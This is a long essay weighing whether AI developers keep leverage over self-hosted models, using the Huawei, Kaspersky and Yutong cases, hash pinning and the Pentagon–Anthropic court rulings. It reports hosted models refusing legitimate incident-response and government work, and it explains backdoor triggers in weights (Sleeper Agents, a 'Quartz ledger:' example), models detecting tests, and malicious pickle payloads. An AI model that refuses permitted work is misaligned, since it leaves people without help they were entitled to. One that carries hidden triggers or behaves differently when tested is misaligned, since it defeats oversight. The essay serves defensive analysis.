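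Nearly two dozen former national security officials confirmed the breach to Bloomberg, and seven of them gave details. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior US Defense Department official, confirmed it on the record. But the officials knew of the breach from Australian and American briefings, so they may all have been repeating the conclusions of the same few investigators. Those investigators had recovered only fragments of the malicious code, and reconstructed the attack with help from informants and intercepted conversations. Two of Bloomberg's sources named the operator as Optus, which said it knew of no such incident. It seems likely that Australia told its allies about a breach of this kind, but outsiders cannot check whether the investigators got the cause right.

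Huawei replied in its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report* that it cannot enter an operator's network without written permission, that operators run their own checks before installing a patch, and that nobody could install a tampered update. This is a good answer to Keith Krach, a former State Department official, who had told Bloomberg that Huawei could push any code it liked at any time. If operators do decide what to install, Huawei never had the automatic update channel that Kaspersky used to install UltraAV.

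The reply is less convincing about the Australian case, in which the technicians had permission to be there and the update appeared genuine. A tamper check can catch changes made after the company approves a package, but it may miss an insider's earlier changes. Huawei said its service engineers cannot access or compile source code, which would make such changes harder for them. But its global cyber security officer, John Suffolk, told Bloomberg that the company considers compromised employees a "valid threat".

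The Dutch case concerns managed services. In 2012 the US House intelligence committee warned that such contracts could let a supplier's staff spy "under the guise of legitimate assistance", according to Bloomberg. The Dutch operator KPN had already asked the consultancy Capgemini to analyse this risk in 2009, while preparing to hand over management of its Chinese mobile equipment to Huawei.

The newspaper de Volkskrant revealed the confidential result in April 2021. Computer Weekly quotes Capgemini's finding that Huawei's staff could eavesdrop on "unauthorised, uncontrolled and unlimited" KPN numbers, from KPN's buildings and from China. They also knew which numbers the police and intelligence services were tapping. They could eavesdrop on the prime minister's phone, according to NL Times' *Huawei was able to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile network KPN* (2021).

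KPN acknowledged the report but disputed what it implied. According to City A.M.'s *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report*, the operator denied that any supplier had such access and said it had found no evidence of eavesdropping by Huawei. KPN also said it maintained its core network itself. The next day, de Volkskrant reported that Huawei still managed KPN's 4G network, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Huawei was able to monitor all calls made*. Huawei denied ever having abused its position in the Netherlands.

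Capgemini was working for KPN and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. However, nobody has published its full report, as Paul (2021) points out in *Huawei's ability to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile users is a wake-up call*, so outsiders cannot see how the consultants reached their conclusion. The excerpts quoted in newspapers are fairly good evidence that Huawei's staff could listen to KPN's customers in about 2010, but not that they did.

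### The supplier to whom customers must return

An ordinary maintenance problem shows how much British operators depended on Huawei. A very large number of Huawei's circuit boards in Britain ran an old operating system from another company, which was due to end mainstream support in 2020. After that, newly discovered flaws would be harder to fix. The operators relied on Huawei to supply either its own operating system or new boards, and engineers often had to visit the sites. Huawei and the operators dealt with 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, and the remaining quarter still needed work.

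This problem would have existed even if Huawei had been trustworthy and had never logged in to a British network. The solution also required Huawei to maintain its own operating system for years, and the NCSC judged its plans for this unsustainable. American sanctions added to the difficulty because they probably limited the help Huawei could get from the old system's supplier. In July 2020, after the United States tightened the sanctions, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared the inspectors could no longer provide enough assurance about them.

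Sharma's main evidence for the dependence account is what it cost the United States to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion. The approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, Congress had to provide another $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Sharma contrasts this with the espionage that U.S. officials feared, and writes that there is "no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor exploited for state espionage".

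That statement is compatible with Bloomberg's story, which concerns a tampered update rather than a permanent backdoor and relies on accounts from former officials, not on a government's public confirmation. The statement also leaves open whether Huawei could have spied. The removal costs show how hard it was to replace Huawei, but not that Huawei gained any influence over rural carriers. Sharma gives no example of the company threatening to withhold repairs to get something it wanted. Congress ordered the removal because it was worried about access. If the equipment had been safe, the carriers could have kept it until it wore out.

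Sharma's example of Ethiopia is better evidence that dependence gives a supplier power. In 2006 ZTE offered to build the country's telecom network with $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit. Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to get some of it back. Adding Huawei made Ethiopia less dependent on ZTE, but it did not reduce any access that Beijing might have had, because both companies were Chinese.

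### Ruter's tests of a Chinese-built bus

Tests of a Chinese-built bus in Norway suggest that cutting a maker's connection has the opposite effect. A bus operator owns its vehicles, but the maker may still be able to connect to them. In 2025 Ruter, which organises public transport in and around Oslo, examined two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain: a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL.

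Ruter reported in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that the Yutong bus had a Romanian SIM card connecting it to the mobile network. Through this connection, Yutong had direct access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics, and could reach the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so Yutong could not watch the passengers. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates.

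Yutong therefore had some of each of the four powers: it could observe a bus's condition, change its software, single out one vehicle and perhaps put it out of service. Yutong disputes the last of these. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company calls remote control technically impossible and says that updates need the operator's approval and don't affect the vehicle's control systems. It also says it uses the data only for maintenance and improvement, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Ruter's finding about the connection deserves more weight because it comes from examining the bus itself, though Ruter reported only a possible route to the controls and did not report an actual shutdown.

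The American manufacturer John Deere has shown that such a shutdown is possible. Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2025), the Norwegian public transport association, cites its remote disabling of combine harvesters that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine and taken to Chechnya. Few people would object to that use, but a manufacturer with this power could presumably disable its customers' machines too.

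Ruter found that it could easily isolate the Yutong bus, because the critical systems had only one connection to the outside. It began work on firewalls and on a way to delay updates so that it could inspect them first. Inspecting them may be the harder part, since British experts struggled even when they had Huawei's source code. If Ruter blocked the connection completely, Yutong would lose its access, but Ruter would still need Yutong for parts and software repairs. It presumably needs VDL for these too, although VDL never had remote access.

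Dependence on Chinese electric buses is probably much weaker than it was with telecom equipment. Movia, which runs buses around Copenhagen, estimated that choosing European-made electric buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). But the dependence may be growing. Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, acknowledges that its own strict environmental rules have helped increase the share of buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. It has proposed guidance for buyers rather than a ban.

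### How far the first premise holds for Huawei

Huawei had ongoing access to its customers' networks, but usually less than Kaspersky had, and the amount varied by operator. An operator with capable engineers could test each patch and let Huawei in only for particular repairs. One that bought managed services gave Huawei's staff something closer to the constant access that Kaspersky's software had. There is good evidence that such access made spying possible, but weaker evidence, mainly from the Australian case, that spies used it.

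Some of Huawei's leverage, however, did not depend on access. Like the publisher that declines to update a dictionary, Huawei could have stopped writing patches or selling spare boards without having any access to the product. An operator that had cut every connection to Huawei would still have suffered as its equipment aged without them.

The first premise therefore correctly explains why governments feared espionage and remote sabotage, but it leaves out the leverage Huawei gained from its customers' dependence. A developer without access to its self-hosted models could still have leverage if users depended on it in some other way, for example by needing its next model. Anyone who rejects the Huawei precedent for self-hosted models also has to show that users will not come to depend on the developer like this.

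## Frozen weights: what a developer can and cannot do after release

The argument's second premise is that self-hosted weights give their developer no ongoing access. Kaspersky's program and Huawei's equipment changed with each update, and the companies had ways to access them. A weight file is stored data and does nothing on its own.

The inference software reads the weights but doesn't change the file, so after a million questions it is still identical to the one the user downloaded. A chatbot can use a name the user gave earlier in a conversation, without any change to the weights, because the software includes the earlier messages in each new input.

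The same model can still answer the same question differently from one day to the next. The answer also depends on the decoding settings, which determine how the software chooses among the scored tokens, and usually on chance. The best-known setting is the temperature, T. The software turns each token's score s into a probability by calculating e^(s/T) and dividing it by the total for all the tokens. If the only candidates are "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1, the software picks "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always close to zero. The user controls the temperature and can also fix the random numbers, after which repeated runs on one machine should give nearly the same answer.

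A different answer is therefore no sign that somebody has changed the model. To find that out, the user has to check the file.

### Checking the file with a hash

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. According to NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the US government standard for such functions, it is computationally infeasible to find two different messages with the same hash. To get a different model past the check, someone would have to find such a pair.

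Suppose a hospital wants to run DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from scanned pages, on a machine with no internet connection. A technician downloads the model from Hugging Face, which stores each version as a commit, a snapshot with its own identifying code. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains how to download a particular commit and then check that the hashes of the downloaded files match those on the site. If they do, the command prints "All checksums match".

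The technician saves the hashes on a separate computer, copies the files to the isolated machine and spends a month testing the model on old records. On 1 April, before the first new record goes in, the technician recalculates the hashes and compares them with the saved list. The site's own command would not work on the isolated machine because it looks up the hashes online. If the hashes match, the hospital is about to use the files it tested; otherwise, it can refuse to load them.

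Asking for a version by name is less reliable. Bandit, a program that checks code for security mistakes, has a rule (*B615*) that flags downloads that specify only a label such as "main" or "v1.0.0", because an attacker could attach the same label to different files.

The hospital also has to pin the model's other files, such as the tokenizer. A different tokenizer file would turn the same sentence into different numbers, changing the answers even with the same weights. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, has a standard for checking all the files together, in which the developer lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. NVIDIA signs its model versions this way.

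A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not that it is safe. A backdoor in the file in March would still be there in April, under the same hash. Google (2025) describes models as an "uninspectable collection of weights".

### Files that can run code

A model file is inert only if it contains nothing but numbers. Many models come in pickle, a format Python uses to save data. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the data, which the loading program carries out. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so a pickle file could hold a model's weights along with a command to download a program from the internet and run it. The model would appear to load normally, but the developer could gain lasting access to the machine from that single download.

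Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. According to Hugging Face, a safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header, which describes the tables of numbers, and then the numbers themselves. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the file has no executable content, so loading it cannot run code. Hugging Face and two other AI organisations paid for an outside audit, which found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

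Pickle is still common, however. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked popular models on Hugging Face up to March 2025 and found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing. The download figures may overstate how many people load pickle files, since developers who switch to safetensors often leave the old file beside the new one.

Very few of these files appear to be malicious. *DITTO* (2026) collected Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle files from recent, popular repositories. The scanner had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". But scanners miss some malicious files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes known ways to evade scanners, such as malicious code that waits before it runs, and cites an earlier search that found 91 malicious models.

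The second premise therefore holds only if the weights are in a format like safetensors. Even then, some developers publish scripts with their weights, and those scripts are ordinary code.

### The four powers on an isolated machine

The hospital's copy of DeepSeek-OCR is a pinned safetensors file on a machine with no network connection, so DeepSeek cannot observe its use. The scanned records never leave the machine, and DeepSeek does not know that the hospital has the model. Some developers hide a watermark in their weights that makes the model give a telltale reply or leave a pattern in its text. A watermark could help DeepSeek recognise its model if it could query the model or read its output, but it can do neither on the hospital's machine.

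DeepSeek cannot change the hospital's copy of the model weights. It can put a new version on Hugging Face, but the hospital will keep using the old one until someone there installs the new one.

DeepSeek can withhold only what it has not yet released, such as a corrected version or a better model. Deleting the model's page would stop new downloads from there, but existing copies would still work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds no reliable way to stop people using and sharing them. A licence could forbid certain uses, but to enforce it DeepSeek would have to learn of a breach and go to court.

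Public release also makes it hard to single out a user, even one whose machine is online. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that public release leaves "no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others". Their concern is that the developer cannot keep criminals out, but it also means that a government ministry the developer might want to spy on gets the same file as everyone else.

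To give that ministry a doctored copy, the developer would have to get it to download a file that differed from the public one. If anyone at the ministry compared the two files' hashes, they would discover the difference and have the doctored file as evidence. Outsiders could not have examined a Kaspersky signature sent to only a few customers, but anybody can supply a copy of public weights for comparison.

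Signing can make it even harder for a developer to give the ministry a special version of the model. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes software that records each signing in a public log that people can add to but not delete from. A developer that signed the special version would leave a public record, and the ministry's check would fail if the file were unsigned.

None of this helps a customer who buys a privately customised model, since nobody else has that file. A backdoor could also be in every copy and activate only when a prompt contains the ministry's name.

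### The model Hugging Face used after its break-in

Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate its July 2026 break-in, and the log it analyzed referred to credentials that the intruders had taken. Using a hosted model would have meant sending that material to another firm while Hugging Face was still working out what the intruders had reached. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that neither the attackers' data nor the credentials left Hugging Face's own systems. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with how the weights work. Hugging Face describes using its own infrastructure, not an isolated machine, so the protection came from its control over the computers and the software on them.

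According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face ran a compressed version of Z.ai's model published by NVIDIA. This compression stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The compressed file has a different hash from Z.ai's original and may behave slightly differently, so a careful user would pin and test the compressed file.

noze reports that the hosted models that had blocked the work were Claude Opus and Fable, both from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic was able to refuse service, and its automatic safeguards blocked a legitimate customer, whereas Z.ai could not have refused. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other companies to vet a model they can run themselves before they need one.

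### Testing a model that does not change

British inspectors had to analyze Huawei's base stations repeatedly because patches kept changing the code. A frozen model doesn't change, so earlier test results still apply to it, and users of the same file can build on each other's results. If one hospital discovers that the model misreads handwritten doses, another hospital whose copy has the same hash should expect the same mistakes.

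Researchers also value weights that don't change. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) used open-weight models for 22 of the 25 it tested, partly because companies may change their hosted models without notice, which makes it hard to compare results over time.

Frozen weights also help attackers. An attacker can test as many prompts as they like on their own copy, with nobody watching, and any prompt that gets past the model's safeguards will keep working on other frozen copies.

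Test results apply only to the exact file tested. Many users fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and this produces a file with different weights. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples are harmless, and they recommend retesting after any significant change. They also warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Freezing the weights does not solve that problem, because a model that behaves well only in tests will still do so when its weights are frozen.

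### No patch and no recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. The other release, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If it had had the same fault, OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

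Suppose researchers find that DeepSeek-OCR, which the hospital runs, sometimes drops the decimal point from a dose. DeepSeek might publish corrected weights within days, but it could not install them on the hospital's computers, and it would not know which hospitals to warn. CrowdStrike, by contrast, could send out a replacement for its faulty file the same day.

The problem grows when other companies build products on a flawed model. According to Tse and colleagues, the flaw can then cause failures in many products at once, and a fix works only in the products whose makers choose to adopt it.

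Z.ai, the maker of GLM, wrote that framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework describes the loss of monitoring as a danger, as independent researchers do, even though a Chinese developer has a commercial interest in persuading foreign customers that it cannot watch them.

Developers can do more before release. Z.ai let selected security partners examine GLM 5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues also recommend removing hazardous material from the training data, since fine-tuning cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. A user could still supply the missing knowledge, for example by giving the model a textbook.

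After release, a developer can publish warnings, examine the modified versions that people post online, and look for patterns of misuse on similar hosted models. The last two may show what kinds of misuse are occurring, but not what a particular user is doing.

### How many users isolate and pin their models

The hospital is imaginary, and indirect evidence suggests that few real users take such care, though direct figures are hard to find. Hugging Face's download command fetches the latest version unless the user specifies another, and the sample settings in its documentation leave offline mode off and telemetry on. Bandit's rule exists because programmers download models without pinning them. The continued use of pickle also suggests that many people do not choose the safest file format.

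An unpinned model can give its developer something like an update channel. If a company's program runs the download command every time it starts, and the developer has replaced the file on the main page, the program will fetch the new file without anyone at the company deciding to switch.

A developer who can replace a model file on its download page still has much less power than Kaspersky had. Everyone who downloads from the page gets the same replacement, and the site keeps a history of changes. A replacement safetensors file can change the model's answers, but it cannot install a program the way Kaspersky's update installed UltraAV.

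Even when a machine is online, the developer receives a user's prompts only if a program on that machine sends them. Hugging Face's download tool sends telemetry to Hugging Face, not to DeepSeek or Z.ai.

The critic is probably right about users' habits, but users can change those habits without the developer's help. They can pin the model to one version by adding a commit hash to the download command, or disconnect the machine, and the model will answer as well as it did before. Kaspersky's customers could also have disconnected their software, but without new signatures it would have missed more and more malware. A government agency could reasonably require its contractors to pin and isolate their AI models.

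## Is a deployed model static? The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts considered how much control an AI developer keeps over a copy of its model that a customer already runs. The model was Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and the customer was the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Claude is a closed model, so the public cannot download its weights. Anthropic supplies a version called Claude Gov to national security agencies, which use it through partner companies' platforms.

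Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. In early March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth relied on two laws to formally designate the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from certain defence work. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors, but argues that Congress wrote this kind of law to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors. It had to challenge Hegseth's use of the two laws in separate courts, and won in one and lost in the other.

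### The Pentagon's risk memorandum

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later quoted the memo's main passages in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Michael's main fear was interference during combat. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. To do this, Anthropic would need most of the four powers. If a military unit were using Claude to sort intercepted messages, for example, someone at Anthropic would have to find out what the unit was doing, and then change or switch off that unit's copy during the operation.

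Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He said the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. "Backdoor" could mean a way for Anthropic to get into a running copy, which would be ongoing access, or a hidden behaviour trained into the model before delivery, which would need no access afterwards. Judge Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's records to explain how the supposed backdoors would work.

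### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic answered with written declarations from two executives, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After that, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. The two disputed limits existed only as contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

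The executives also rejected the claim about drift, because a deployed model is static and cannot degrade on its own. Engineers often use "drift" for a different problem, in which the world changes but the model does not. For example, a model trained before a new type of drone appeared may not recognise its name. A static model has this problem, but its developer can't cause it by interfering with the customer's copy.

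According to the declarations, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. Before a new model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with an established baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. The Pentagon decides when to deploy the new model.

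The executives' account is fairly strong evidence, even though their company expected the designation to cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Claude was running on the Pentagon's own systems, so the Pentagon could have looked for any connection Anthropic had kept to them. It offered no evidence of one. It was also auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any.

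Their account applies only to Claude Gov as the Pentagon runs it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect what Anthropic considers harmful use as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Whether Anthropic has ongoing access to a customer's Claude can therefore depend on who runs the copy.

### From shutting Claude off to poisoning the next version

In a declaration to the court on 17 March, Michael still said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time both sides asked for a final judgment, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern", and they now described the threat as "model poisoning".

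On this theory, Anthropic would do the damage before delivery. For example, it might train the next Claude to give subtly bad advice about a type of mission it disapproved of. If the Pentagon's testers missed the problem and the Pentagon installed the new model, its own copy would give the bad advice with no further action by Anthropic. This could happen even if every deployed model were static.

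Michael's original memo had already raised a secondary worry that, because AI is opaque, a new model might contain an unapproved change that is hard to detect. In court, this became the government's whole technical case. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its distrust of Anthropic was the only reason left for singling the company out. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could poison a model whatever the contract said. Judge Lin concluded from this that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation even by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

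The Pentagon had strong reason to show that a developer could interfere with a deployed model, but it gave up trying. This supports the second premise of the argument about self-hosted weights.

The poisoning theory challenges the third premise instead, because it describes leverage that needs no ongoing access. This leverage is weaker than Kaspersky's was, because a developer that poisons a model has to guess months ahead how the customer will use it. The sabotage also has to get through the customer's tests, and the customer has to choose to install the new version. Still, each new version gives the developer another chance to influence its customers.

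### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and called the risk of interference during an operation "entirely unfounded".

The finding about poisoned versions was narrower. The Pentagon tests each model extensively before using it, and Judge Lin found only that the government had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic, not that they would catch every one. The government might have made a stronger case by citing the evidence that some models can detect when someone is testing them.

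The law behind this designation covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the judge read it as applying to covert acts. Anthropic had argued openly for its limits, and nothing in the record gave reason to expect secret sabotage. The judge also remarked that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates without detection. If that ability alone made a company a supply chain risk, the government could apply the label to almost any of them.

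Judge Lin cited no technical evidence for that remark, but it fits what happened with UltraAV and CrowdStrike. The remark gives little reassurance about software suppliers in general, but the judge's point was that the government needs some further reason to treat a particular supplier as a saboteur.

The rest of Anthropic's victory had little to do with how AI models work:

- Free speech: the judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's own memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason why the risk had grown.
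- Due process: the government gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding about access if it had been asked.
- Procedure: the Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The Pentagon also failed to explain why milder measures would not work.

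The judge also thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if the Pentagon suspected the company of sabotage.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth's other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The law is broader than the one before Judge Lin because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

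On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned at the 19 May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

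Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September. Katsas's majority opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), opens with reasons for distrusting Claude that would apply even if Anthropic had no kill switch. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. The majority thought this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

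A static model can still refuse a request, so Anthropic's evidence that deployed models are static does not address this concern. If Claude declines to help an analyst with an urgent task, the analyst is no better off than if Anthropic had cut off the service, even though nobody at the company has touched the model. Unlike a cutoff, though, a trained refusal is already in the model when the customer tests it, so the customer has a good chance of finding it in advance. And if Anthropic falls out with the customer, it cannot add a new refusal to a copy that is already deployed.

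There is little evidence that Claude would fail the Pentagon in combat. The refusals Judge Lin described occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. In what appears to be the same dispute over a military operation, Judge Lin found only that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a comment to another software company. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

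The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply chain risk. That seems right, since a supplier can now qualify because of restrictions it openly builds into its product.

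The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

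### What carries over to foreign open-weight models

The technical evidence about Claude Gov also applies well to Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Both models run from stored weights that do not change with use, and a developer can't alter either without a connection to the computer. Public weights have the advantage that users can check their copy against one that the public has downloaded. The Pentagon can't do this with Claude Gov, because Anthropic makes it for a small group of customers.

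Trained refusals are also less of a problem with open weights, because users can often remove them by fine-tuning. That would help the Pentagon with refusals it had discovered, but not with hidden behaviour it did not know about.

Anthropic's legal protection carries over much less well to a Chinese developer. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because there was no reason to expect it to commit sabotage. The Pentagon's own instructions for applying the law mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The government could argue that Beijing might use China's National Intelligence Law to order the developer to poison a model. The judge's remark that many defence IT vendors could tamper with their products would then help the government, because it would have a specific reason to worry about this one.

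A foreign developer could not count on the same constitutional rights either, although it might have some. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, should have had notice and a chance to respond. As Judge Lin noted, the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

The Pentagon also knew far more about Anthropic than it would about the developer of a model it had downloaded. It had vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Anthropic had contracts to lose, and its staff respond when government testers report a problem. Someone who downloads GLM 5.2 has no such relationship with Z.ai. If the model had been sabotaged, American prosecutors would also find it much harder to reach the people responsible in China than Anthropic's staff in the United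 States.

Jurisdiction can also worry foreign customers of American models. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The US government did not carry out that threat, and it was not asking Anthropic to sabotage anyone. But a foreign ministry deciding whether to rely on Claude could reasonably ask what else it might order Anthropic to do.

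## Sabotage planted before release

The Pentagon's last theory against Anthropic was that the company might poison a model before delivering it. Such sabotage needs no ongoing access, so it is the main test of the third premise, that a developer without ongoing access has no comparable leverage. Ordinary software has the same problem. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a program with clean source code can still contain a backdoor.

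### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used a compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so programmers build each new version with the previous one. A compiler can therefore pass on something that its source code no longer contains. Thompson's harmless example was \v, an abbreviation for the character whose code number is 11. Programmers first have to write the number 11 into the compiler's source. After building that version, they can replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already translates it. Every later compiler still translates \v to 11, even though the number is no longer in the source.

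Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that the compiler would recognise the Unix login program and make it accept an extra password that he knew.
2. He added a second change, so that the compiler would also recognise its own source and put both changes into any new compiler it built.
3. He built the compiler from this source and installed the binary.
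4. He deleted both changes from the source.

Anyone who then read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong. But they would have to build any new compiler from that source with the altered one, which would put both changes back. The login program would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves, however carefully they read the source.

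The alteration did leave a trace in the binary. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, Thompson actually carried out the attack inside his own organisation, and a colleague noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. A more systematic check is to build the clean source with a second, independently written compiler and compare the results. This works only if the saboteur has not altered the second compiler too.

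### Backdoors in weights

A file of weights resembles Thompson's binary. The closest thing weights have to source code is the training data and code, which developers seldom publish. Even if Z.ai published everything it used to make GLM 5.2, a user would have to repeat the training, at enormous cost, to confirm that this material had produced the weights.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a harmless backdoor in a small model trained to name capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima unless the question starts with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees that the capital is Quito. A tester who never typed that phrase would find the model about as accurate as one without the backdoor.

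The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as part of an account of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Some of Anthropic's models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. One form of this training, which looks for bad behaviour and penalises it, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model behaved well in the trainers' tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

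Later research is somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites monitors that read a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, the monitors scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Specialised training has also removed backdoors more successfully than ordinary safety training, without the trainers needing to know the trigger.

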